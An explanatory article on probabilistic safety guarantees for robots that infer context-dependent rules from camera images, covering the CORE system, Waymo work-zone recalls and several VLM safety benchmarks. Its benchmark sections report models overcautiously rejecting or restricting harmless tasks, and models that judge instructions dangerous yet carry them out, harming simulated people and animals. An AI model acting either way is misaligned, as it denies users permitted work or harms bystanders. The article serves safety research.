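# Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Robots That Infer Context in Unseen Environments

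## What contextual safety asks of a robot in an unfamiliar place

Contextual safety in robotics is safety that depends on what a scene means, including its signs, people, local customs, and the purpose of each surface. It goes beyond the older requirement that a robot avoid collisions. Suppose a delivery robot in a warehouse meets a row of traffic cones across an aisle. Its depth camera detects every cone, and its planner finds a wide enough gap. The robot drives through without touching anything, which fully satisfies the collision requirement, but it enters an area that somebody has closed.

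Self-driving cars have made this mistake on public roads. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo robotaxis drove between the cones closing off freeway lanes near San Francisco and entered active construction, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In six earlier events in Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. According to the filing, the driving system failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. None of the 13 events led to a collision or an injury, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* notes, so a test that counted only collisions would have passed all of them. Waymo updated its software in June. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after, among other things, three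 of them entered another construction closure, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Roads are an easier setting in one respect, because self-driving cars work in a heavily mapped world with fixed traffic laws, as the Oxford AI safety researcher Fazl Barez points out in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026). His article is mostly about robots that have neither such maps nor such laws.

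Contextual safety is also different from task success. A robot can reach its goal by going through the closed aisle, which breaks the rule, or it can obey the rule by stopping at the cones and never reach its goal.

Contextual safety also differs from refusing harmful commands. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, no matter who makes them. But a harmless request to a robot may be dangerous to carry out in a particular room. In Barez's example of a kettle, the tilt, the flow and the path of the arm are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a check on the words "pour the water" could not distinguish the two cases.

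Terms for contextual safety are not yet standard. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes action safety (physical limits such as collisions and joint forces), decision safety (whether an action suits the situation) and human-centred safety (whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy). Contextual safety covers decision safety and part of human-centred safety, mainly social norms such as keeping a polite distance. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses "semantic safety" for roughly the same thing.

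### Buffers, barriers and surfaces

In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) present CORE, a system that lets a mobile robot work out such rules from its own camera images. They sorted the rules into three kinds for their experiments.

Contextual buffers surround objects that make the space near them dangerous or off limits. A forklift may move without warning, so the robot should keep well away from it, and the floor around a wet-floor sign may be slippery. People get a buffer too, partly out of courtesy. Boston Dynamics' *put it in context with visual foundation models* adds the example of a ladder. The company's four-legged robot Spot can easily detect a ladder and steer around it, but it should also recognise the object as a ladder so that it avoids walking underneath.

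Contextual barriers come from the arrangement of several objects. A single cone restricts very little, but a line of cones closes off an area. Scattered cones may mean nothing, and two cones beside a doorway may mark the entrance. The robot therefore has to judge the arrangement, which it cannot do by classifying objects one at a time.

Contextually appropriate traversal concerns which ground the robot should drive on. A robot can drive on both a lawn and the pavement beside it, but only the pavement is meant for travel. In one of the CORE tasks, the robot's controller tries to mount a pavement over the kerb even though a ramp is available. In such cases, there may be no warning object in view.

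Of the six simulated tasks in which the controller heads somewhere unsafe, three involve buffers, two involve surfaces and only one involves a barrier, so the line of cones used to illustrate the idea represents a kind of rule that has been tested fairly little. All three kinds of rule limit where the robot may be, but many contextual rules concern other things, such as how fast to pour coffee or whether to let people out of a lift before going in. Ravichandran and colleagues leave rules that change over time to future work.

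### When the right rule changes or is in dispute

A row of cones closes a corridor where workers are repairing the floor. Then the fire alarm goes off, and the corridor becomes the shortest way out. Perhaps the robot should go through to free the other exit for people, or perhaps it should stay where it is to keep the corridor free for them. Reasonable building managers could disagree. The cones look the same as before the alarm, and a robot that reasons only from camera images has no access to the sound that changed the rule.

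People can also overrule signs. Later in November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls, one of them over manual traffic control, where a person directs the vehicles (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). In Los Angeles in 2022, a food-delivery robot kept trying to get past police tape until somebody lifted the tape, and it then rolled through the crime scene. Its operator, Serve Robotics, told reporters that its standard procedure is to reroute and never cross such tape, but that the robot's human supervisor "believed they were being waved through", as Police1 reported. TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn't have* (2022) attributed the error to humans. Whether the crossing was an error depends on who lifted the tape and what authority they had, and a picture of the tape is not enough to determine that.

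This matters for any guarantee, because no one can count violations until someone has decided on the rule. In the CORE experiments, the researchers set the rules. Few people would dispute their rule for the cones, but they set the limit for the forklift at one metre, and another team might have chosen two.

### What an unseen environment leaves the robot

An alternative is to write the rules down before the robot arrives, which works for a factory cell. Kim and colleagues argue that it cannot work in open settings, because tasks, constraints and contexts combine in effectively unlimited ways, and the rare combinations carry much of the risk. The robot also has to know when each rule applies. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a compromise: a planner with an explicit store of constraints, a small trained model that picks out the ones relevant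 to the task and scene, and a procedure for adding new constraints, since no fixed store covers every situation. Feng, Zhang and Bansal have a person state the rules in ordinary language while the robot is running, which requires someone who knows the building.

Ravichandran and colleagues gave a language model the same general safety instructions as CORE but had it write its rules before the robot set off. It wrote generic rules, such as avoiding hazard indicators, which prevented the unsafe behaviour in about 5 of 30 simulated runs. CORE, which chose its rules on the spot, prevented it in 28. The researchers designed these tasks to require context, so we can infer little from the results about how often a working robot would meet such a situation. The results do suggest that general rules written in advance seldom help in those situations.

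An unseen environment, then, is a place for which the robot has no prior map, no list of hazards and no site-specific safety rules. It does not arrive with nothing. In the CORE setting it has:

- a camera that records colour and depth, so that each pixel comes with an estimate of how far away the thing in it is;
- odometry, a running estimate of the robot's own movement;
- a dynamics model, which predicts how the robot moves under a given command;
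- general guidelines, such as "follow pedestrian social norms".

The robot also has what its AI model learned in training, which is a great deal. That training probably included wet-floor signs, even though the robot has never been in this building.

### From a rule in words to a change of speed

The nominal controller carries out the task. It might just steer towards the next waypoint, and it may command unsafe motion. The safe set is the collection of robot states, here mostly positions on the floor, that satisfy the safety rules. The robot has an estimate of this set, which can differ from the true one. A safety filter sits between the nominal controller and the motors and changes each command as little as possible to keep the robot inside the estimated safe set.

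In CORE, the estimate starts with a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. In the inference step, the VLM is given an image of the row of cones and should answer, in a short formal notation, that the space between the cones is unsafe and the rest of the floor is fine to drive on. The grounding step then turns this rule into a region of physical space: a second model finds the cones in the image, the software marks the area between them, and the depth readings place that area on a map of the floor. The last step is enforcement. Suppose the robot is 0.4 metres from the edge of the closed area and the nominal controller commands 0.35 metres per second straight ahead. With CORE's settings, the filter allows an approach of at most 0.10 metres per second at that distance, so it sends 0.10 to the motors. Stopping would also be safe, but it would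 change the command more than necessary.

Later steps in this chain do not correct earlier mistakes. If the VLM overlooks the cones, the filter will enforce the wrong boundary even though it works correctly.

Kim and colleagues argue for safety modules separate from the model that plans the robot's actions, some to interpret the scene and others to enforce physical limits. They grant that training the planning model to respect context improves its typical behaviour, but object that this leaves nothing to stop a bad decision from reaching the motors when the model meets something unfamiliar. A conventional collision filter can stop such decisions, but someone has to specify the unsafe regions in advance.

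Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues make a similar case in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, April 2026). They recommend explicit written rules for the AI model, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes information about safety, according to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). Barez, a co-author, has since called for stricter safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arm cannot enter. CORE only partly meets that demand, because its filter works independently of the VLM but enforces a boundary that comes from the VLM.

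DARPA, the US military's research agency, also funds this work through *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*, a call for one-year projects of $100,000 to $300,000 each. The call seeks research on how far anyone can assure that robots running on foundation models (large, broadly trained AI models, including VLMs) will "behave only as directed and intended". DARPA accepts probabilistic assurances if they come with clear assumptions, and it invites proofs that some assurances are impossible. SAFRON helped to fund both CORE and the *Science Robotics* article, and five of CORE's six authors also co-wrote the article, so the two are not independent sources.

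### The formal problem

Write $x_t$ for the robot's state at time $t$, $u_t$ for the command that reaches the motors and $u_t^{\text{nom}}$ for the command that the nominal controller proposed. Let $S^*$ be the true safe set, which for simplicity stays fixed during a run, and $\hat S_t$ the robot's estimate of it at time $t$. The dynamics model has the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, with $f$ and $g$ known: the state changes partly by itself and partly in proportion to the command. The problem is to choose commands such that

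$$\Pr\left[x_t \in S^* \text{ for all } t\right] \ge 1-\delta,$$

while keeping the change $\|u_t - u_t^{\text{nom}}\|$ as small as possible. The number $\delta$ is the tolerated risk. With $\delta = 0.1$ the robot may have at most one chance in ten of ever leaving the true safe set during a run, though what exactly that chance ranges over needs care. The demand for small changes matters too. Without it, a robot that starts in a safe spot could meet the condition by never moving.

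Ravichandran and colleagues state the problem a little differently. They define the safe set as the overlap of the regions given by the rules the robot has *inferred*. Under a literal reading of this definition, a robot that overlooks the cones has no rule about them, so it can drive between them without leaving its safe set. Their proof is more demanding than their problem statement because it deals with the distance to hazards the robot has not detected. But for the guarantee to mean what a bystander would expect, the condition itself must include the true safe set.

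Whenever the robot is outside $S^*$, it is either outside its own estimate or in a part of the estimate that is wrong. So

$$\Pr[\exists t: x_t \notin S^*] \le \Pr[\exists t: x_t \notin \hat S_t] + \Pr[\exists t: x_t \in \hat S_t \setminus S^*].$$

The first term on the right is the risk that enforcement fails, and the second is the risk that the robot enters a hazard it mistook for safe ground. If enforcement fails in 1% of runs and $\delta$ is 0.1, perception may lead the robot into danger in at most 9% of runs. Perception seems to be the main source of failure in CORE's simulations. Three of the 60 runs failed, none because of enforcement. In two, the VLM did not identify the hazard in time. In the third, noise in the depth readings put a phantom obstacle on the map and blocked a robot that was behaving safely. This last kind of error adds to neither risk term and affects only how much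 the nominal command is changed.

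## Inferring safety rules from camera images

A robot can enforce only the rules it has, so the source of those rules largely determines which hazards it misses. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm told to put a cup of coffee next to a laptop. The arm could carry the cup over the laptop without touching anything, but a spill would ruin the laptop, so the arm should go around it.

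### Four places a rule can come from

A person can state the safety rule, as in the system by Feng, Zhang and Bansal. If someone tells the robot to keep drinks out of the space above a laptop, the robot doesn't need to know anything about spills. But it won't have this rule unless someone thinks of the laptop in advance.

A language model can also derive rules from a list of the objects in the scene. In a system by Brunke and colleagues (2025), image-recognition software labels what the camera sees, and a language model reasons over the labels without receiving the image. From "cup" and "laptop" it can probably infer the danger of a spill. But the labels may not indicate whether the cup is full, and Sosa Guzmán and colleagues point out that the model has no access to anything the labels leave out.

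In CORE, the VLM receives the live image, so it could detect the coffee itself, but it doesn't receive the task. The same scene therefore produces the same hazard regions whether the robot is carrying coffee or a wooden cube. This matters less for a mobile robot, which mostly causes harm by where it drives, but the task can still change which areas it should avoid. For example, a cleaning robot on its way to mop up a spill should enter the area around a wet-floor sign that a delivery robot should avoid.

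Sosa Guzmán and colleagues give the VLM both the image and the task. The VLM first decides whether to reject the task outright. It should reject a request to heat a metal cup in a microwave, for example, because no choice of path would make that safe. If it accepts the task, it outputs pairs of objects and a spatial relation to avoid, chosen from above, below, inside, between and collision. For the coffee, the rule is that the cup must not pass above the laptop. If the arm is moving a cube instead, this rule should disappear. But the system takes only one picture, before the arm moves, so it would miss a laptop that someone puts down afterward.

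In simulation, the arm completed the coffee task without entering the hazard region in 60% of runs, compared with 10% for plain obstacle avoidance. A variant that gave the model only the task succeeded in 47% of runs, and one that added a written description of the scene succeeded in 7%, so a poor description can apparently be worse than none.

### How CORE turns an image into predicates

CORE's VLM receives each image together with a fixed prompt. The prompt never mentions cones or wet-floor signs. It defines five general categories, and the VLM has to decide what in the image belongs to them:

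- metric obstacles, which physically block the robot's path;
- hazard indicators, which imply that the area around them is dangerous;
- socially restricted zones, such as the space around a person;
- semantic barriers, which are objects arranged to signal "do not enter";
- navigable surfaces, which people intend for travel.

The VLM then writes its rules as predicates. A predicate combines a spatial operator with a class of object to name a region. For example, AROUND(wet_floor_sign) means the sign and the floor near it. Ravichandran and colleagues use four operators.

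| Operator | Region | Verdict the prompt prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| ON | A surface | Safe if the surface is meant for travel, otherwise unsafe |
| NEAR | An object | Unsafe for every solid object |
| AROUND | An object and its surroundings | Unsafe for hazard indicators and for people |
| BETWEEN | The area between several objects of one class | Unsafe if they form a line, curve or perimeter that blocks the way; safe if they are scattered or mark an entrance |

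The operators' names are a little misleading. The prompt describes NEAR as a collision buffer, but the software marks only the object's own pixels, as it does for ON. BETWEEN is more seriously limited because it accepts only one class of object, so the notation cannot directly express a barrier made of a cone and a barrel, or of a single cone beside a wall. It also cannot directly express rules about speed. The researchers note that CORE would work with other operators, so these are limits of the version they tested.

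The VLM answers in a fixed order, first writing a brief justification, then listing the relevant classes, the unsafe predicates and finally the safe ones. Language models generate text from beginning to end, so the justification can influence the predicates only if it comes first.

For a hospital corridor with a wet-floor sign, a correct answer would begin with an explanation that the floor is meant for travel but the sign indicates danger nearby. It would then list ON(floor) as safe and AROUND(wet_floor_sign) as unsafe. The software subtracts the unsafe regions from the safe ones, so the robot can travel on the corridor floor except for a patch around the sign.

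The VLM produced suitable rules in four of the five trials of this task. In the fifth, the sign was visible in the image, but the VLM listed only a trash can and a table, which it marked as obstacles, and the floor, which it marked as safe. Its justification for not using AROUND was that "there are no hazards or social entities".

After this miss, ON(floor) explicitly marked the slippery floor as safe. A check on format or consistency would not have caught the error, because the answer was well formed and its justification agreed with the predicates. The answer also included no indication of uncertainty that the rest of the system could have used. Ravichandran and colleagues list this as a limitation of CORE, because they model an average error rate and don't estimate the VLM's uncertainty about a particular image. The robot keeps taking images, so the VLM may identify the sign later, unless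 it repeats the mistake.

### How often the predicates are right

To choose a VLM, the researchers compared five open models on 100 images from their own experimental settings. They compressed all the models to run on a single graphics card. The last column below gives the distance CORE's robot would cover at its top speed of 0.35 metres per second while waiting for one answer.

| Model | Safe predicates correct | Unsafe predicates correct | Time per answer | Distance covered |
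|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 67% | 2.2 s | 0.8 m |
| Llava 13B | 0% | 0% | 2.7 s | 0.9 m |
| Gemma 3 27B | 91% | 85% | 4.1 s | 1.4 m |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 77% | 73% | 26.6 s | 9.3 m |
| Llava 34B | 49% | 56% | 6.0 s | 2.1 m |

Llava 13B scored zero because it wrote ordinary prose instead of the required notation. Qwen3-VL reasons at length before answering but was still less accurate than Gemma 3 27B, which the researchers chose for CORE. The smaller Gemma model takes half as long to answer but gets the unsafe predicates wrong about twice as often (33% against 15%). It might still be the better choice if its errors varied from image to image, since the robot would get almost two answers for each one from the larger model, but Ravichandran and colleagues leave that question open.

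The 85% score matters most because the guarantee for CORE builds on it. If it means 85 correct answers out of 100, the true rate for such images could plausibly be between about 77% and 91%. The rate could fall outside that range in a building that looks different from the test settings.

The researchers then removed parts of the prompt and ran Gemma 3 27B again on the same images. Without the written justification, accuracy fell from 91% to 61% on safe predicates and from 85% to 77% on unsafe ones, though each answer took only 2.8 seconds. So the justification improves accuracy, mostly in identifying where the robot may go. The scores do not distinguish between a floor that the VLM failed to list, which only stops the robot, and a lawn that it wrongly listed as safe.

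Removing the safety logic (the instructions on when each operator applies) had a smaller effect, leaving scores of 90% on safe predicates and 80% on unsafe ones. Ravichandran and colleagues conclude that the safety logic helps the VLM identify hazards. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. Even if five images changed and all five got worse, chance alone would move all five in the same direction about one time in 16.

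### Newer models and the effect of structure

All five models are well behind current ones. In November 2026, Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared seven other models, most of them newer, on hazards for a robot arm. They tested each model with a plain prompt, which asked it to describe its decision in a set format, and with their own structured tools, which required it to call predefined functions. One function rejects the task, and others, such as "avoid above", take the names of two objects. The table gives the percentage of hazards each model missed and the percentage of acceptable tasks it wrongly rejected.

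| Model | Missed, prompt | Missed, tools | Wrongly rejected, prompt | Wrongly rejected, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 7.5 | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 60.3 | 25.6 | 9.3 |
| Gemini ER 2 | 13.2 | 41.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 23.6 | 10.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

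The best models miss very few hazards. The tools made GPT-4o usable, but they increased the miss rate for four of the seven models. With the tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from missing almost no hazards to missing nearly one in four. Claude Fable 5.1 also missed more hazards, but its F1 score, which penalises false alarms as well as misses, rose from 77.6 to 89.5, so it must have raised far fewer false alarms.

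The researchers write that a stronger model can replace GPT-4o without changes to the rest of their system. This is true of the software interface, but the error rates seem to depend on the combination of model and prompt, so anyone who swaps the model has to measure them again. The study also covers only nine tabletop scenarios, so a model that does poorly on one of them can lose many points.

A further test with GPT-4o shows why a high detection rate means little by itself. Every version of the system correctly rejected all 96 runs of tasks that no robot should carry out, such as putting a fork in a toaster. But with the image and no tools, GPT-4o also rejected 78 of 93 runs in which a careful path would have been enough and 49 of 90 in which there was no hazard. With both the image and the tools, it rejected none of these 183 runs. With the tools but a scene description instead of the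 image, it wrongly rejected 54 of them.

### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

A model can identify an action as dangerous and still carry it out. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with LBJ-Bench, a set of 91 hazardous and 12 harmless simulated household scenes. In one hazardous scene, the robot is told to close a microwave, but a cat is sitting in the door's path. The hazardous tasks cannot be completed safely, so the robot should refuse them.

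The researchers tested twelve VLMs in two roles. As a judge, the model received the image and the instruction and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether following the instruction would pose a safety risk. As an agent, it controlled the arm by choosing movements such as "pick" and "place", and it could refuse at any point. The agent's instructions did not mention safety. The researchers used the simulator's record of the objects' final positions to determine whether harm had occurred.

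Ten of the twelve models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky. When acting as agents, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70% of runs, and they still caused harm in 26% and 24%. GPT-6 Luna, the kind of cheaper model that might well control a real robot, judged 96% of the instructions risky but refused in 13% of runs and caused harm in 63%. Across all twelve models, harm was most common (50%) when the danger was visible only in the image, as with "turn on the stove". It fell to 25% when the wording of the instruction was enough to show the danger.

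Those judging scores probably overstate the models' ability, because the researchers asked the yes-or-no question only for hazardous instructions. A model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The researchers also set the models' reasoning effort to low. But the gap for a model like GPT-6 Luna is too large for these details to explain.

In 49% of the harmful runs, the agent's written comments never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The agent misread the scene in only 9%, for example by taking a lit stove to be off. In 16%, it saw a danger and tried to work around it. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guarded against the wrong danger. The agent wrote these comments after choosing each action, so they are imperfect evidence of why it chose that action.

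Having the agents reason before acting made almost no difference to harm, which was 41.0% with prior reasoning and 39.5% without. In CORE, by contrast, the written justification helped a great deal, possibly because it has to be about safety. An agent that plans how to grasp a pan can write several sentences without considering who is next to it. Reminding the agents that the people and animals in the images were living beings did reduce harm, from 37% to 30%.

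Chang and colleagues also tested eight vision-language-action models, which output arm movements directly and cannot refuse in words. These caused less harm, mainly because they could rarely complete the tasks. When the researchers trained one of them, π0.5, on harmless versions of similar tasks, its harm rate rose from 19% to 35%.

In CORE, the VLM only judges, which avoids the gap between judging and acting. But the filter needs a description of what to avoid and where, not just a yes-or-no judgment.

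*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores these parts of an answer separately, on 1,632 tasks. The model chooses one of six responses: proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, proceed under stated constraints, recover from a failure, or hand over to a human. A second AI model then checks whether the first identified the risk correctly and whether its next action and constraints are adequate. On the 1,092 tasks with a single image, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right response in 72.6% of cases, also identified the risk in 69.6%, and got every part right in 56.1%. So when it chose the right response, it nearly always identified the risk too, and it failed more often on the next action or the constraints. The check on constraints is lenient, because an answer passes if it covers half of those in the reference answer, and a robot following only half of the necessary constraints could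 still drive into a hazard.

The same models were also overcautious. Claude Opus 5.5 needlessly restricted 49% of the harmless single-image tasks and GPT-6 Astra 42%, while they wrongly allowed only 5% and 7%, respectively, of the tasks that called for caution. In LBJ-Bench, the typical error was too little caution. The two benchmarks differ in many respects, but this contrast would be expected if models look for danger when asked directly about safety and overlook it when given a job to finish. CORE always asks about safety directly, so the contrast suggests checking it for false alarms as well as missed dangers.

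The images in EmbodiSafety come from AI-generated video, which let Cui and colleagues include accidents that nobody could safely stage. These images may be easier or harder to interpret than those from a real robot's camera. The instructions also contain much of the information, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% on the single-image tasks with image and instruction, and 32.3% with the instruction alone.

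### Recognising a hazard in time

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tests three small open VLMs (7 to 8 billion parameters) on real recordings from three mobile robots moving among people and obstacles. The models classified 34,912 moments as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. They received between 2 and 32 recent images and, in some tests, readings from the robot's distance and motion sensors.

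No configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe moments. The best overall accuracy was 73.4%, only 1.8 percentage points higher than the 71.6% that answering "safe" every time would have scored.

One configuration of the model InternVL warned before 84 of the 86 unsafe events. Of these warnings, 15 came too late to brake, 51 came more than five seconds earlier than necessary, and only 18 came between those limits. Counting every warning as a success favours a model that warns often.

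These results are weak evidence of whether VLMs understand signs or cones, because the correct labels depended almost entirely on distance and contact. A moment counted as unsafe if a person was within 0.6 metres of one robot, or if an obstacle was within 0.35 metres of another. Farooq and colleagues deliberately left these thresholds out of the prompt, so the models had no definition of how close was "potentially unsafe". Larger and newer models may do better, but it is probably more practical to measure distances with sensors.

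### Using the VLM only to adjust caution

*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) describes a system called AlphaAdj. Its safety filter gets the locations of obstacles from ordinary geometry. A small VLM receives only the camera image and a question about how strongly the robot should yield to what is in view, and it outputs a single number between 0 and 1.

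The system doesn't wait for the VLM to write this number out. It reads the probability $M(d)$ that the model assigns to each possible digit $d$ after the decimal point, and takes the average:

$$s=\frac{1}{10}\,\frac{\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,M(d)}{\sum_{d=0}^{9} M(d)}.$$

If the model assigns 60% probability to the digit 5 and 40% to the digit 4, the caution score $s$ is 0.46. A full query takes 0.158 seconds on average, compared with about four seconds for CORE's written answer.

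The score changes one setting of the filter, $\alpha$, which limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. A smaller $\alpha$ means a slower approach. Distance and speed alone determine an upper limit $\alpha_{\text{cap}}$, and the VLM can only lower $\alpha$ from there, to no less than 0.10:

$$\alpha = 0.05+(\alpha_{\text{cap}}-0.05)(1-\tilde s).$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the caution score after a curve has stretched differences in the middle of the scale. Suppose the robot is 1.5 metres from an obstacle and moving at 0.25 metres per second, which gives a cap of 0.40. In Chen and Chandra's test images, a cardboard box scored 0.357 and a person 0.513, which become 0.31 and 0.62 on the stretched scale. So $\alpha$ is about 0.29 for the box and 0.18 for the person, and the robot may approach the person at only about 62% of the speed allowed for the box.

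In simulation, the robot using AlphaAdj passed a person with 1.55 metres of clearance and a same-sized object in the same place with 1.14 metres. The three methods without a VLM left the same clearance for both. The extra clearance also helped when people moved. With geometry alone, the robot hit people who crossed its path at 0.7 to 0.9 metres per second, whereas with AlphaAdj it avoided collisions at speeds up to 0.85. The VLM's scores are fairly crude, though. A barrel scored 0.479 and a hospital bed 0.553, both higher than a single person. GPT-5.6 was too slow to use live, but on five matched pairs of scenes it separated people from objects by an average of 0.80, compared with 0.14 for the robot's VLM.

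The filter recalculates its command 60 times a second without waiting for the VLM. It uses the latest score unless that score is more than 1.8 seconds old. Without a valid score, $\alpha$ goes back up to the cap, so when the VLM fails, the robot moves with the least caution the geometry allows. It then behaves like the geometry-only controller, which hit people who crossed its path.

CORE's filter also keeps running while its VLM works, but a miss in CORE can remove the boundary entirely. AlphaAdj limits the damage from a miss by limiting what its VLM can express. AlphaAdj can slow the robot's approach to each cone in a row, but the robot will still drive between the cones if the gap is wide enough, because the gap contains no obstacle.

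## Turning rules into safe regions and limiting the robot's motion

The predicate AROUND(wet_floor_sign) doesn't specify a position or size. Before a filter can enforce it, the software has to find the sign, decide how much floor counts as "around" it, and work out where that floor is relative to the robot. CORE does the first two steps in the camera image, then maps the result onto the floor. This keeps the software simple, but the robot's safety margins have no fixed size in metres.

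### From named objects to pixels

Grounding starts with segmentation, which assigns the pixels of an image to objects. CORE passes the VLM's list of classes to SAM3, a segmentation model that finds objects described in ordinary words. For the class "wet_floor_sign", SAM3 returns a mask, the set of pixels that show the sign.

The software then applies each operator to the masks. ON and NEAR leave a mask unchanged. AROUND dilates the mask, growing it outwards by a set number of pixels. BETWEEN takes the convex hull of all the masks in a class, which is the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around them. For a row of cones, the hull contains the cones and whatever is visible between them.

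Each predicate now corresponds to a set of pixels, and the software subtracts the unsafe sets from the safe ones:

$$\mathcal I_{\text{safe}}=\Big(\bigcup_j \mathcal I_j^{\text{safe}}\Big)\setminus\Big(\bigcup_k \mathcal I_k^{\text{unsafe}}\Big).$$

The hull suits a straight row of cones. If the row is L-shaped, the hull also covers the space between the two arms, which may be open floor. A stray cone elsewhere in the picture stretches the hull in a similar way. The hull reaches from the bases of the cones to their tips, so the floor it covers also depends on the camera's height. If the tips are higher than the camera, the hull covers all the floor visible through the gaps. If the camera looks down over the cones, the hull covers only a strip of floor behind them, and the rest of the closed area stays marked as safe on the map.

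### From pixels to the floor

The depth reading $d$ of a pixel turns its column $u$ into a sideways position:

$$x=\frac{d\,(u-c_x)}{f_x}.$$

Here $c_x$ is the central column of the image and $f_x$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. A matching formula gives the height. CORE's simulated camera has $c_x=250$ and $f_x=274.9$, so a pixel in column 300 at a depth of 5 metres shows something 0.91 metres to the right of the camera's axis. The software collects these points in a grid of floor cells, each 0.2 metres wide.

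Ravichandran and colleagues keep only points between 3 and 7 metres away. They discard closer points because nearby objects block the camera's view and make the VLM more likely to err, and farther points because depth readings get worse with distance.

The formula also gives the size of the margin around a sign. CORE dilates masks with a 50-pixel kernel, which normally adds about 25 pixels on each side. In metres, that comes to:

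| Distance to the sign | Sideways margin, simulated camera | Sideways margin, Spot's camera |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.27 m | 0.14 m |
| 7 m | 0.64 m | 0.32 m |

The same rule produces a margin half as wide on the physical robot, because its camera has twice the focal length in pixels. Even the widest margin is below the one-metre limit the researchers set for the forklift. The margin extends farther toward the robot, because a low camera foreshortens the floor. If the simulated camera is level and half a metre above the floor, 25 rows of pixels in front of a sign 5 metres away cover about 2 metres of floor. This extra length may be why the robot usually kept its distance when it drove straight at a hazard.

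Neighbouring pixels in the image may also show points that are far apart in the room. When dilation adds pixels around a sign, some may show a wall several metres behind it, and the software then places unsafe points at the wall.

*From Words to Safety* avoids these problems by applying the margin after locating the object. It builds a three-dimensional model of each object named in a rule, flattens the model onto a floor map, and subtracts a buffer in metres from the distance to the object. A 0.25-metre margin around cars therefore stays the same at any viewing distance. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues) fits smooth solid shapes to the objects. For the rule "not above the laptop", it copies the laptop's points to a height beyond the arm's reach and fits one shape around both sets, forming a column over the laptop. Building its map takes 50 to 200 images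 of a scene in which nothing moves except what the arm carries, whereas CORE has to start driving with whatever it has seen so far.

A region that is too large also causes failures. Feng, Zhang and Bansal compared their system with an earlier method that tended to draw oversized masks. On rules such as "avoid the rugs", the earlier method's masks kept the robot from reaching its goal in 45% of simulated runs, compared with 5% for their system's masks.

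### Counting the evidence in each cell

For each cell, CORE keeps a running count of safe and unsafe points and estimates

$$\Pr[\text{cell is safe}]=\frac{n^{\text{safe}}}{n^{\text{safe}}+n^{\text{unsafe}}}.$$

In CORE, the estimated safe set $\hat S$ contains the cells where this fraction is at least 0.5, so a tie counts as safe. *OGM-CBF* (2024) applies a similar threshold to the probability that a cell contains an ordinary obstacle, but counts a cell exactly at the threshold as occupied.

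Counting points keeps a few stray ones from closing a well-observed cell. It also preserves earlier observations in the grid. When the robot turns to avoid a sign, the sign leaves the camera's view, but its points stay on the map. Chen and Chandra's AlphaAdj has no such semantic map, so it handles the same problem by holding the caution score for as long as the same obstacle remains the most relevant one.

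The drawback is that when the VLM misses the sign in an image, it still lists ON(floor), so every visible patch of floor around the sign gains safe points that later images have to outweigh.

How much each image counts depends on distance. On a flat floor, a cell's width in the image is proportional to $1/d$ and its height to roughly $1/d^2$, so the number of points it receives falls with the cube of the distance. An image from 4 metres away puts about 3.4 times as many points in a cell as one from 6 metres away. Suppose the more distant image contributes 10 points and the closer one 34:

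- If the VLM misses the sign from 6 metres and recognises it from 4, the safe fraction is 10/44, or 0.23, and the cell closes.
- If it recognises the sign from 6 metres and misses it from 4, the fraction is 34/44, or 0.77, and the cell opens again.

So one miss at close range can erase an earlier correct detection. CORE's probabilistic bound, by contrast, treats a single detection as enough.

The margin around a sign can shrink in the same way even when the VLM makes no mistakes. In simulation, a cell half a metre to the side of the sign is inside the margin when the robot is 7 metres away but outside it when the robot is 4 metres away. The cell is then classified as safe because the closer image supplies about five times as many points.

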